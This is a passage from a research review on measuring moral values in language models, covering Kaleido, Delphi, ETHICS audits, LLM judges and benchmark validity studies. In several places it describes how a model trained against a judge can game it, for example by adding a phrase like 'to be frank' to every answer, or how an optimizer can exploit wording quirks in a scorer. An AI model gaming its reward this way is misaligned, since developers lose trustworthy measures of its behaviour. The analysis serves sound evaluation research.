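Another study by Sorensen and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility. Raters compared Kaleido's lists of items with GPT-4's. When the researchers switched off the filter that drops items with low relevance scores, Kaleido's average list grew from 8.2 to 11.2 items, and its lists beat GPT-4's on accuracy 64% of the time, up from 59%. The filter did help when list length was held about equal (69%), but longer lists seem to have looked more accurate to raters. Two raters gave the same answer about accuracy only 46% of the time.

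For valence, raters saw about 700 items from 100 held-out situations. They accepted 92% of Kaleido's labels and 93% of GPT-4's, yet Kaleido matches GPT-4's label on only 81% of held-out items. If every item had just one acceptable label, raters would have to reject at least one label wherever the models differ, so the two rejection rates would add up to at least 19%, but they add up to only 15%. Unless the 700 items were unusually easy, raters sometimes accepted two different labels for the same item, perhaps "supports" from one model and "either" from the other.

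Agreement was weakest for relevance. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 judgments on each of the same 700 items and correlated Kaleido's score with the share of people who called the item relevant. The correlations for the five model sizes, from smallest to largest, were 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25. The largest model had the lowest correlation even though accuracy at predicting GPT-4's lists rose steadily with size, from 66% to 89%. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest model's scores are overconfident.

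The test was hard because GPT-4 had listed all the items and raters called the great majority relevant. Kaleido would surely do better on a mix that included cases like punctuality and the dinner. The raters were also noisy, with a kappa of only 0.07. If that figure is treated as the correlation between two raters, the average of 18 ratings has a reliability of about 0.59, and even a perfect scorer would correlate with it at no more than 0.77. Correcting for this raises Kaleido's correlation from 0.30 to about 0.39, which is still weak. Kaleido can probably distinguish a relevant value from a random one, but its score is a poor guide to which of several plausible values people consider relevant. An optimizer that pushes a relevance score from 0.7 to 0.95 is relying on the score for this second distinction.

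### Agreement across groups of people

Sorensen and colleagues also examined whose values GPT-4 had written down. They recruited 613 people, making an effort to reach marginalized groups, and asked whether they personally agreed with 683 items about 100 situations. Participants agreed 81% of the time. They also reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, whereas the crowdworkers in the quality check had suggested missing items only 0.35% of the time. In many of the 30% of cases, participants answered "yes" without naming the perspective, or wrote something that didn't fit the scheme of values, rights and duties.

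The team ran 32 tests for differences by age, gender, race, politics and four other traits. Two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the study could have missed a moderate difference. White participants agreed with 80.5% of items and Black participants with 81.7%, with standard errors of 3.1 and 3.6 points, so only a gap of about nine points or more would have been significant. Some groups were very small (two participants were Muslim), and all participants lived in the United States.

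Averages can also hide disputes over single items. Eight of nine conservatives, but only four of sixteen liberals, agreed that personal responsibility counts against giving people things for free. Sorensen and colleagues picked out this item because of its large gap, so part of the gap may be due to chance. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) gives a better reason for caution. He clustered people by values inferred from their earlier judgments, and these clusters were far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size. People may therefore disagree in systematic ways that questions about age or race don't pick up.

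### From separate scores to a verdict

Kaleido's verdict on an action, as described earlier, adds up relevance times valence over all the items it lists. To keep the arithmetic short, let valence be the probability of "supports" minus the probability of "opposes". With invented numbers, the lie that protects a friend's feelings might come out like this:

| Item | Relevance | Valence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
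| Honesty (value) | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| Friend's well-being (value) | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 |
| Duty to tell the truth | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.72 |
| Duty to be kind | 0.7 | +0.8 | +0.56 |
| Right to truthful information | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| **Verdict** | | | **−0.37** |

The verdict goes against the lie. If Kaleido instead gave the duty to tell the truth a relevance of 0.3 rather than 0.8, its product with the valence would shrink to −0.27 and the sum would become +0.08. The verdict would then favor the lie, even though every valence is still right. An error in relevance changes the sum by the error times the valence, so it has the largest effect when the valence is strongly positive or negative.

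Listing a consideration twice has the same effect as doubling its relevance. Kaleido removes near-duplicates, but it compares values only with values and duties only with duties, so honesty and the duty to tell the truth can both stay in the sum. The verdict therefore depends partly on how many different names each side's concerns are listed under.

The verdict can also indicate how contested an action is. Kaleido can return probabilities p for "supports", "opposes" and "either" instead of a single signed number. Their entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one answer has all the probability and about 1.1 when the three are equal. Sorensen and colleagues compared 687 moral scenarios of low ambiguity with 680 of high ambiguity, and norms that crowdworkers thought nearly everyone accepts with norms they thought most people don't. Entropy was higher for the ambiguous and controversial cases, although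 Kaleido was not trained to predict ambiguity or controversy. Both tests compared cases from the two ends of the scale, which is easier than ranking ordinary cases by how much people disagree.

A system that looks for considerations on every side may find disagreement where there isn't any. To test for this, Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten plainly bad actions, such as genocide and neglecting your child, and ten plainly good ones, such as making a friend smile. Kaleido listed nothing in favor of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones. They rightly call this limited evidence, since a system that fails on 14% of such cases would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. Several descriptions also make the answer obvious ("lying to someone just to hurt them"). Kaleido's outputs are less consistent for ordinary actions. For honking ten times at a driver who cut in, it lists respect for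 others as opposing the honking, but explains that honking may *show* respect.

### Delphi's accuracy

Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido's verdicts on four datasets without training it on any of them (zero-shot testing). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Majority" is the score for always giving the most common answer, and "recalibrated" is Kaleido's score after a simple statistical model adjusts its outputs to each dataset's labels.

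| Dataset | Majority | Kaleido | Recalibrated | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (offensive posts) | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS (short scenarios) | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories (short narratives) | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (everyday norms) | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on these four datasets. Recalibration adds nearly 15 points to Kaleido's score on Social Chemistry, so its weak result there comes partly from using the answer categories differently. On ETHICS and Moral Stories, a model that learned only from GPT-4's lists predicts crowdworkers' verdicts much better than chance, which is evidence that the lists contain moral information.

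Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by converting the four datasets into one format. Social Chemistry supplied about 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgments. People made fewer than 1.7 million decisions, because the team used templates to multiply the data. One template reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which the team labeled as something society rejects. The team also combined actions with different contexts and rephrased statements as questions.

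The preprint by Jiang and colleagues reported 92.8% accuracy for Delphi and compared it mainly with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which scored 60.2%. The 2025 journal version adds GPT-4, at 79.5%. These models are now old, so the gap is mostly of historical interest, but the effect of adding labeled examples to the prompt still matters. With some examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8%, higher than GPT-4 without any. Much of GPT-3's original deficit apparently came from unfamiliarity with how this dataset words and sorts its answers.

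The 92.8% comes from 1,000 held-out cases. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. As with ValuePrism, the raters were judging an answer they had already seen, which is an easier test to pass than matching an answer they gave independently. Jiang and colleagues also scored Delphi automatically. One version merged "positive" with "discretionary", so calling a neutral act good didn't count as an error. The 78% on Social Chemistry in the table was calculated with all three classes kept separate. Critics dispute whether a model should match the crowdworkers' labels at all, but even if it should, how well Delphi matches them depends a good deal on the scoring rule.

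### Language models as value judges

By 2026, many researchers were using a general-purpose language model as the scorer and checking it against a small set of human ratings. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate how strongly a response expresses one of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 to 6. Three data science undergraduates rated 150 of the same responses. For each value, the team correlated GPT-4o's ratings with each student's. The average correlation across students and values was r = 0.75, compared with 0.76 between students. On a second scale, from −2 for rejecting a value to +2 for endorsing it, the figures were 0.74 and 0.76.

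By this measure GPT-4o is about as good as another student. But it rates each response only for the two values in conflict, which leaves about 30 responses per value. With so few, a true correlation of 0.75 could plausibly be measured as anything from 0.53 to 0.87, and an average over ten values could hide a value that GPT-4o judges badly. GPT-4o also agreed more closely with Qwen3.6-plus, another language model (0.80), than with the students. This might be a method effect from similar training, or models might rate more consistently than undergraduates.

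Other studies find both stronger and weaker agreement. In *ValueFlow* (2026), a language model's scores for 224 question-answer pairs had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, but the pairs covered 56 values, so each value had only four pairs. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports agreement of 0.48, from 51 participants who each rated ten responses for six values. Half of those values were irrelevant to the scenario, which should have made agreement easier, since a judge gets credit for seeing that an irrelevant value is absent. Having many people rate alone is also closer to how a varied public would read a chatbot's answers than having two or three annotators work from the same guide.

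A good scorer should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The scorer in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) falls short of this. It detects which values a text mentions, then labels the text's stance on each. Its kappa with human annotators was about 0.62, while two annotators reached 0.75 with each other on detection and 0.81 on stance.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) finds that human annotators agreed with language models more often than with each other. Two annotators per text picked the main value in 1,000 Russian texts. A single annotator matched 78% of the labels that two language models had jointly chosen, while the two annotators matched each other on only 62% of the texts. If each person independently departs from the models' label 22% of the time, both will match it on 0.78², or 61%, of the texts, which is close to the observed 62%.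 People's departures were mostly scattered, so the models' label was closer to a consensus than one person's choice was.

Agreement also varies with what the judge has to decide. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compared several LLM judges with one human annotator on 50 answers per value, and found the strongest agreement on harmlessness. Relevance is harder to judge, and no scorer can agree with every person when people disagree with each other. For *VIAS* (2026), two people decided whether an assigned workplace value, such as transparency or leadership, was relevant to the central decision in each of 20 scenarios. They gave the same answer 75% of the time, but both said yes so often that they would have agreed 71% of the time by chance. The resulting kappa is about 0.14, not much better than the 0.07 for Kaleido's raters.

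Some of the disagreement may come from asking models to rate each text directly with a number. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a different project from the similarly named one, scores how intensely a text expresses a value by ranking it against other texts. Its scores were closer to people's ratings than a language model's direct ratings were on 60% to 79% of samples, depending on which of four models it was compared with.

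Later projects can also inherit a dataset's gaps. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) used a language model to sort ValuePrism's items under Schwartz's values, then had ten psychologists mark 3,000 of these assignments as correct or incorrect. Only one psychologist judged each assignment, so agreement between the experts can't be computed.

### What agreement leaves open

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Suppose half of a model's answers are honest, and a phrase like "to be frank" appears in 90% of the honest answers and 10% of the dishonest ones. A judge that checks only for the phrase would agree with people on 90% of these hypothetical answers, for a kappa of 0.80, which is higher than any kappa for an LLM judge above. If a developer then trains the model against this judge, the model can learn to put the phrase in every answer. The judge would then score every answer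 as honest and be correct only on the answers that are.

If a scorer rewards a phrase that usually accompanies honesty, rather than honesty itself, more ratings of ordinary answers won't reveal the problem. A better test changes one without the other, by adding the phrase to a lie or deleting it from a true statement. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they wrote 259 situations that add context to simple actions. Delphi's judgment always shifted in the same direction as people's, and it got the size of the shift right in 74.5% of cases. This rules out the crudest shortcuts, such as condemning every sentence that contains "killing", but only for the kinds of context they added.

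Agreement figures also cover only the sampled texts. If one answer in 200 has a feature that fools the judge, a sample of 150 has a 47% chance of containing none. Like the moralizing answers in the earlier example, the feature could go unnoticed until someone selected for high scores.

The most direct remedy is to collect human ratings after the scorer has made its selections. When Delphi re-ranked a story generator's candidate sentences, Jiang and colleagues had people rate the finished stories on qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty. These ratings were 12% to 31% higher than for the strongest alternative methods, and the writing was no worse. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, the judge agreed with people slightly better on responses personalized to express particular values (0.51) than on the originals (0.44). But Delphi chose only among sentences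 to which the generator already assigned high probability, and this applies far weaker optimization pressure than thousands of training updates against the same score.

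## Expert audits of items, labels and verdicts

The raters in agreement studies are mostly crowdworkers and students. People trained in ethics can also check whether the items and labels are about the construct they are named for. Two philosophers have done this for ETHICS, and other researchers have tested Delphi with psychologists' questionnaires and political questions.

### Relabeling ETHICS

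In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabeled 100 random prompts from each of the three ETHICS categories named after moral theories (utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics). The original labels came from crowdworkers, and nobody on the team that built ETHICS had professional training in ethics.

| Category | Problem | Share of prompts | 95% interval |
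|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Philosophers disagree with the label | 19% | 13–28% |
| Utilitarianism | Prompt lacks necessary context | 17% | 11–26% |
| Deontology | Prompt lacks necessary context | 8% | 4–15% |
| Deontology | Knowing what is physically impossible is enough to answer | 18% | 12–27% |

The intervals are wide because each sample is small. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin give no error rate for virtue ethics, and they don't report how often they agreed with each other.

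Some of the 19% may be ordinary disagreement between people, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had already discarded pairs that divided the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would find them. In one pair, the narrator learns of a cancer diagnosis either on their birthday or at their wedding, and the workers ranked the birthday as less bad. Philosophers' expertise in utilitarianism gives them no special knowledge of what Americans find pleasant.

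The philosophers agreed with the crowdworkers on 81% of the pairs they judged, which limits what high accuracy on this task can mean. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested agreed with the crowdworkers on 81.9% of ordinary test pairs. A model that scores much higher may understand pleasantness better than the philosophers do, or it may have learned the habits of one group of workers.

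The missing context is partly a convention. ETHICS assumes normal circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. That assumption is reasonable for a quiz but riskier in a scorer that someone uses to judge a real firefighter.

### Why pleasantness isn't utilitarianism

The category's name would be misleading even if every label were correct. Hendrycks and colleagues chose pleasantness because pleasure and pain strongly affect well-being. But many utilitarians reject hedonism, the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Suppose a woman is perfectly content, but her husband is hiding an affair. A hedonist would say that her life is going well so far. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences could say that it is going badly, because she wants a faithful husband and doesn't have one.

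The items count only one person's well-being, and they also leave out the choice of what to do. In another ETHICS pair, someone goes on a first date and their mother insists either on receiving texts or on coming along. The task is to pick the version that is more pleasant for the person on the date, while a utilitarian would ask what somebody should do.

The deontology category has a similar problem, since three moral theories produce the same label for one of its items. The item describes a high school teacher and asks which responsibilities follow: giving students feedback, cooking them dinner or letting them cheat. A deontologist might say the role creates an obligation to give feedback. A rule utilitarian, who favors whichever rules produce the most well-being, would give the same answer because schools work better that way. A virtue ethicist would say a conscientious teacher gives feedback.

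An item that separated deontologists from utilitarians would need a conflict, such as whether a teacher may break a promise to the class if this would make everyone slightly happier. Many deontologists would say no, and a utilitarian who judges each act on its own would say yes. A rule utilitarian might also say no, so the item would have to ask for the reason too. The current deontology score is better described as measuring how well a model recognizes reasonable excuses and job responsibilities. Even that description is too generous for the 18% of prompts that depend on physical impossibility. For example, a model can reject the invented excuse "but your dog is on the Moon" for not walking the dog without knowing anything about obligation.

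Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin doubt that moral theories are the right starting point, since philosophers built them to systematize moral considerations, not to measure anyone's reasoning. They prefer questionnaires that psychologists have validated across cultures. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, still uses the older design's categories, including a utilitarianism category that tests judgments of well-being.

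### Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) adapted three psychological questionnaires for Delphi. One measures how far someone's morality rests on autonomy, community or divinity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures support for impartial beneficence (everyone's welfare counts equally) and instrumental harm (a greater good can justify harming some people).

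People answer these questionnaires on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi returns only good, bad or discretionary. For the first questionnaire, the team therefore rewrote each statement as ten prompts, such as "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong". Each prompt scored one point if Delphi's answer supported the statement and half a point if it was neutral.

Delphi's answers ranked autonomy above divinity and community, and care and fairness above the other moral foundations, with loyalty last. They agreed with every scenario based on impartial beneficence and with none that justified harm for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the answers mirror the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of Delphi's labels.

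Parts of this profile are fragile. In the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so no foundation stood out. To find differences between foundations, the team added milder opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and counted how often Delphi rejected them. But a patriotic person could easily agree with that statement. Delphi's answers also varied within a single construct. Its support for the claim that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition was 3.5 out of 10, while its support for the same claim about following scripture was 10 out of 10.

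The team then checked whether the profile predicted Delphi's verdicts on longer stories:

- **Sacrificing one person to save others.** Delphi rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar, and rejected the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas, as predicted. But it accepted pulling a switch that would kill one worker instead of five.
- **Harmless but disgusting acts.** People whose morality centers on autonomy tend to tolerate these, so the team expected Delphi to do so too. It condemned all five, including a family eating their dog after a car had killed it.
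- **Breaches of convention.** Delphi labeled 11 of 16 as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, although people had rated such acts as odd and barely wrong at all.

Jiang and colleagues answer the ketchup case by saying they deliberately included social conventions in Delphi's training data, citing psychologists who doubt that anyone can draw a coherent line between conventional and moral norms. But the data also extends beyond social conventions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. A developer who rewarded a model for avoiding Delphi's "bad" class would penalize breaches of convention and health risks along with cruelty.

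### Contested political issues

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) compared Delphi with users of ISideWith, a website that matches people to US political parties. Rystrøm turned the site's questions on social issues into statements, had a language model write variations of each, and recorded Delphi's probabilities for yes, no and neutral.

He first tested whether Delphi's answers are less certain when people are more divided. For an issue with two sides, he measured division as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of people on one side. This gives 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a split of 90 to 10. Division had no detectable relationship with the entropy of Delphi's answers, and Delphi's confidence was high on most questions, controversial or not.

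One possible cause is that some of the training data, including ETHICS, excludes hard cases. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar weakness in three models trained on ETHICS. Given one contested and one clear case, the models were less certain about the contested one only 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rystrøm also measured how close Delphi's probability of "yes" came to the share of each party's supporters who said yes. On average, it was 11 percentage points closer to Democrats than to users overall, and 14 points further from Republicans. The comparison favors parties whose supporters are nearly unanimous, since a confident yes can't be close to the share in an evenly split group. That could help explain why a small left-wing party matched Delphi slightly better than the Democrats did, but it doesn't explain the distance from Republicans. The website's users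 are not a representative sample, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Delphi's verdict on abortion also depends on the version. Fraser and colleagues cite press reports that an early version answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Neither answer conveys that Americans are divided on abortion. In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues quote, 59% wanted it to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal.

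### From describing opinion to issuing verdicts

Talat and colleagues argue that more representative data would not solve the underlying problem. An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, contrasts moral judgment with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and anyone could check it on a scale. An average of moral judgments cannot be checked this way and often reflects the majority view. In parts of Europe the majority is prejudiced against Roma people, and a scorer trained there could learn to treat that prejudice as correct. People can change their neighbors' opinions by arguing with them, but with a trained model there is nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

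Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that combining the views of consistent people can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose three raters judge an evasive reply to a friend. They agree that the reply is wrong if both it is a lie and lying is wrong in this situation, and that it is acceptable otherwise.

| | Is it a lie? | Is lying wrong here? | Is the reply wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
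| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Most raters say the reply is a lie, most say lying is wrong here, and most say the reply is fine. A scorer trained on majority labels would learn all three answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that nobody can build a benchmark of ethics. Such a benchmark would compare a model's answers with correct ones, so it presupposes that some moral claims are true and that people can find out which. Moral realists believe there are such truths. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false because there are no objective values for them to describe. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes or something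 similar, and so are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that AI researchers assume realism without defending it, though they don't try to settle the dispute themselves.

This shows that an ethics benchmark rests on a disputed assumption, but not that such a benchmark is impossible. They add that even if realism is true, a test can't cover the endless variety of real situations. The same is true of a driving test, and it limits how far a good result generalizes without making the test meaningless. Snoswell and colleagues hold the more moderate view that ground truth is generally out of reach except in extreme cases. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to stay within such cases by avoiding dilemmas. The 19% disagreement suggests that, at least for pleasantness, they didn't fully succeed.

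Delphi's makers reply that they are describing people's judgments, not endorsing them. They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for the principles behind people's judgments of particular cases. They argue that working from examples leaves less room for researchers to impose their own values. They accept that crowds can share prejudices. They also note that Rawls later wanted such judgments and general principles of justice to correct each other, and say that Delphi supplies only the judgments.

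This defends the dataset fairly as a record of what certain people said. It supports the method less well, because Rawls restricted his 1951 procedure to the considered judgments of competent judges, a much stricter standard than a quick crowdsourcing task meets. The defense also doesn't extend to using Delphi to choose actions. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do on learning that 70% of annotators think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong. The percentages alone don't settle this, and anyone who turns them into a reward has decided that the majority should prevail.

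### Scoring named values instead

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, since values always belong to someone. A developer could then claim that a model fits a stated set of values in a stated context. Kaleido's format suits this approach because it can list honesty as a reason against a white lie and kindness as a reason for it, without deciding which matters more.

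The approach works better for values than for duties. Happiness can be a value simply because people cherish it. But suppose a scorer gives a duty to tell the truth a relevance of 0.8 for the white lie. This could mean that people would often mention such a duty, which an error theorist can accept, just as an atheist can accept a description of what a religion forbids. It could also mean that the duty exists and applies to the lie, in which case an error theorist would say that the correct score is zero for this and every other duty. Kaleido defines a duty as something that gives a person a reason to act whether or not they want to, which fits the second meaning, but its training on GPT-4's lists can only support something like the first.

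People can use a duty score as a description without assuming that the duty is real, but rewarding a model for a high score treats the duty as a reason that should guide behavior. Choosing which duties to score also means taking sides. Listing a duty to protect family honor as a reason against a daughter's choice of husband gives that duty some standing, while omitting it means siding against the people who believe in it. Scoring each duty separately at least lets someone who rejects that duty set its weight to zero.

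Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether reasonable people could hold a verdict, whether the reasons given for it are adequate, and whether similar cases get similar treatment. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models with some ground truth and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Judges would still need a standard for what is unreasonable, but people who disagree about white lies can often agree that cruelty for fun is unacceptable.

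### How other benchmarks compare

Many of these faults are common in tests of language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often targeted contested concepts such as harmlessness.

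The reviewers were experts in machine learning and language processing, not ethics. They could check whether a paper defined harmlessness, but had no special authority to judge whether the definition was good. They also disagreed fairly often, with an average kappa of 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them reviewed.

Moral benchmarks depend more on their definitions than many other benchmarks do. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to be generally valid despite several flaws, and anyone can check its answers by doing the arithmetic. ETHICS has no comparable check on whether its utilitarianism items are about utilitarianism. The review also describes a mild form of optimization that needs no reward model, in which researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark and those methods come to fit that particular test over time.

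### What reading the items can't reveal

Researchers have used models trained on ETHICS to steer game-playing agents, and the error rate of the items doesn't determine how such a model will behave. For utilitarianism, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to minimize

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where U is the model's score, s₁ is the scenario that the workers ranked as more pleasant, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Suppose 19% of the labels are wrong at random. The loss is then lowest when σ equals 0.81 for the truly better scenario, which means scoring it log(0.81/0.19), or about 1.45, above the other. The model would still rank every pair correctly, just with less confidence. If the wrong labels instead all involved one subject, such as illness, the model would learn to rank those scenarios backward. An audit that reported only the 19% could not distinguish these two cases.

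A scorer trained on sound items can still make strange mistakes that its labels don't contain. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one of their trained models scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than the narrator's severe car accident.

The Delphi auditors avoided part of this problem by questioning the trained scorer directly, but they didn't search for prompts with high scores. Such a search could exploit small changes in wording. The ETHICS model scored "My cup is half empty" at −1.7 and "My cup is half full" at 0.2, so an optimizer could gain 1.9 points by changing one word without changing the situation described.

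## Correlation studies of whether scores track the named value

Correlation studies test whether a score has convergent and discriminant validity. They are attractive for moral values because researchers can run them without first agreeing on the correct score for any single text.

In most of these studies, the language model is a respondent that fills in a questionnaire or makes choices, and the researchers infer which values it expresses. Fewer studies examine a model as a scorer of text that someone else wrote. A model can express a value in its own answers but score it inaccurately in text, or the reverse. A finding about respondents applies to scorers only if its cause is also present when a model scores text. For example, a preference for the word "yes" could affect both roles.

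### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the standard design in 1959. Researchers measure several traits with several methods and tabulate the correlations between all the measures in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The smallest version has two traits and two methods. Suppose researchers measure care and honesty in a few hundred chatbots, once with a questionnaire that each chatbot answers about itself and once with an LLM judge that reads its conversations. Each chatbot gets four scores, so there are six correlations. Suppose also that every standardized score has the form

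score = a × value + b × method + noise

The method term captures whatever raises all of a chatbot's scores under one method. This might be a tendency to agree with any statement on the questionnaire, or a polished writing style for the judge. Suppose care and honesty correlate at ρ = 0.3, and the method terms are unrelated to the values and to each other. Two scores correlate at a² if they share only a value, at a²ρ + b² if they share only a method, and at a²ρ if they share neither.

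| Pair of scores | What they share | Mostly value (a² = 0.6, b² = 0.1) | Mostly method (a² = 0.2, b² = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care questionnaire, care judge | Value | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Honesty questionnaire, honesty judge | Value | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Care questionnaire, honesty questionnaire | Method | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Care judge, honesty judge | Method | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Care questionnaire, honesty judge | Neither | 0.18 | 0.06 |
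| Honesty questionnaire, care judge | Neither | 0.18 | 0.06 |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes three requirements from this design. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even when their methods differ. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do. Sharing a method shouldn't make measures of different traits correlate much more.

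The "mostly value" scores meet all three requirements. In the "mostly method" column, the two care scores barely correlate, while the judge's care and honesty scores correlate at 0.66. This is a method effect of size b² = 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60.

Method effects become more serious under optimization. If a policy learns a style that raises the judge's method term, its care and honesty scores rise together. A developer might take each increase as confirmation of the other, even though the policy's care and honesty have not changed.

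### Ethics benchmarks and general ability

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 that test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 that test safety. They labeled each benchmark with a concept, based on what its makers said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middle ones, and four that mainly tested whether a model followed the answer format. They then correlated the models' rankings on every pair of the remaining 48.

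Model rankings on capability benchmarks agreed well, but reasoning benchmarks agreed about as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Rankings often agreed weakly or not at all between safety benchmarks that shared a label. Ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, as did benchmarks for bias, privacy and unsafe behavior. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

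The team also used item response theory, which models the answer to each question. In its simplest form,

P(model m answers item i correctly) = σ(θₘ − dᵢ)

where θₘ is the model's level on some trait, dᵢ is the item's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this equation once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and measured how often each version gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. If separate traits predict the hidden answers better, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

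Using separate traits improved this figure by 0.012, both for pairs of capability benchmarks and for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark. The improvement was 0.032 for safety benchmarks that shared a label. By this measure, an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark resemble a single test as much as two capability benchmarks do.

The largest improvement, 0.062, was between benchmarks for refusal (declining harmful requests) and those for over-refusal (wrongly declining harmless ones). Desai and colleagues treat this as a success, since developers designed over-refusal tests to catch something that refusal tests miss. But models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, so a single trait, caution, might raise one score and lower the other. The shared-trait equation can't represent that, because a higher θ always raises both scores.

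The ethics result also depends on very few benchmarks, with only two in the item-level analysis, ETHICS and MoralChoice. ETHICS measures how well a model matches crowdworkers' labels. The team dropped the clear cases from MoralChoice because the scores no longer separated the models. In the highly ambiguous dilemmas that remained, the score is how likely the model is to choose a given action. Even if both benchmarks are good tests, there is little reason to expect the same models to score highest on both.

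General ability probably explains much of the link with capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size. If two benchmarks each correlate with size at 0.8 and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.64. Desai and colleagues did not remove this factor but suggest that future studies do. Someone who picks the model with the best ETHICS accuracy may therefore mostly be picking a capable model. This finding concerns models taking the test and doesn't show that a classifier trained on ETHICS labels gives higher scores to cleverer text.

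To look for method effects, the team regressed the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and LLM judge), the coefficients were 0.14 for a shared concept and 0.28 for a shared format. When the team grouped the formats into LLM judge and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.53 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.06.

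The 0.53 is weaker evidence about judges than it appears. In this subset, LLM judges score only refusal benchmarks, and all of those except one multiple-choice version, so benchmarks that share a judge almost always share the refusal concept too. The "everything else" group is almost all reasoning and comprehension tests, which correlate with each other anyway. To separate the effect of the judge from that of the concept, a test would need LLM judges to score reasoning as well.

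Their evidence on single benchmarks is easier to interpret. BBQ measures social bias with questions about short passages. For example, one passage says only that Maria and John go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

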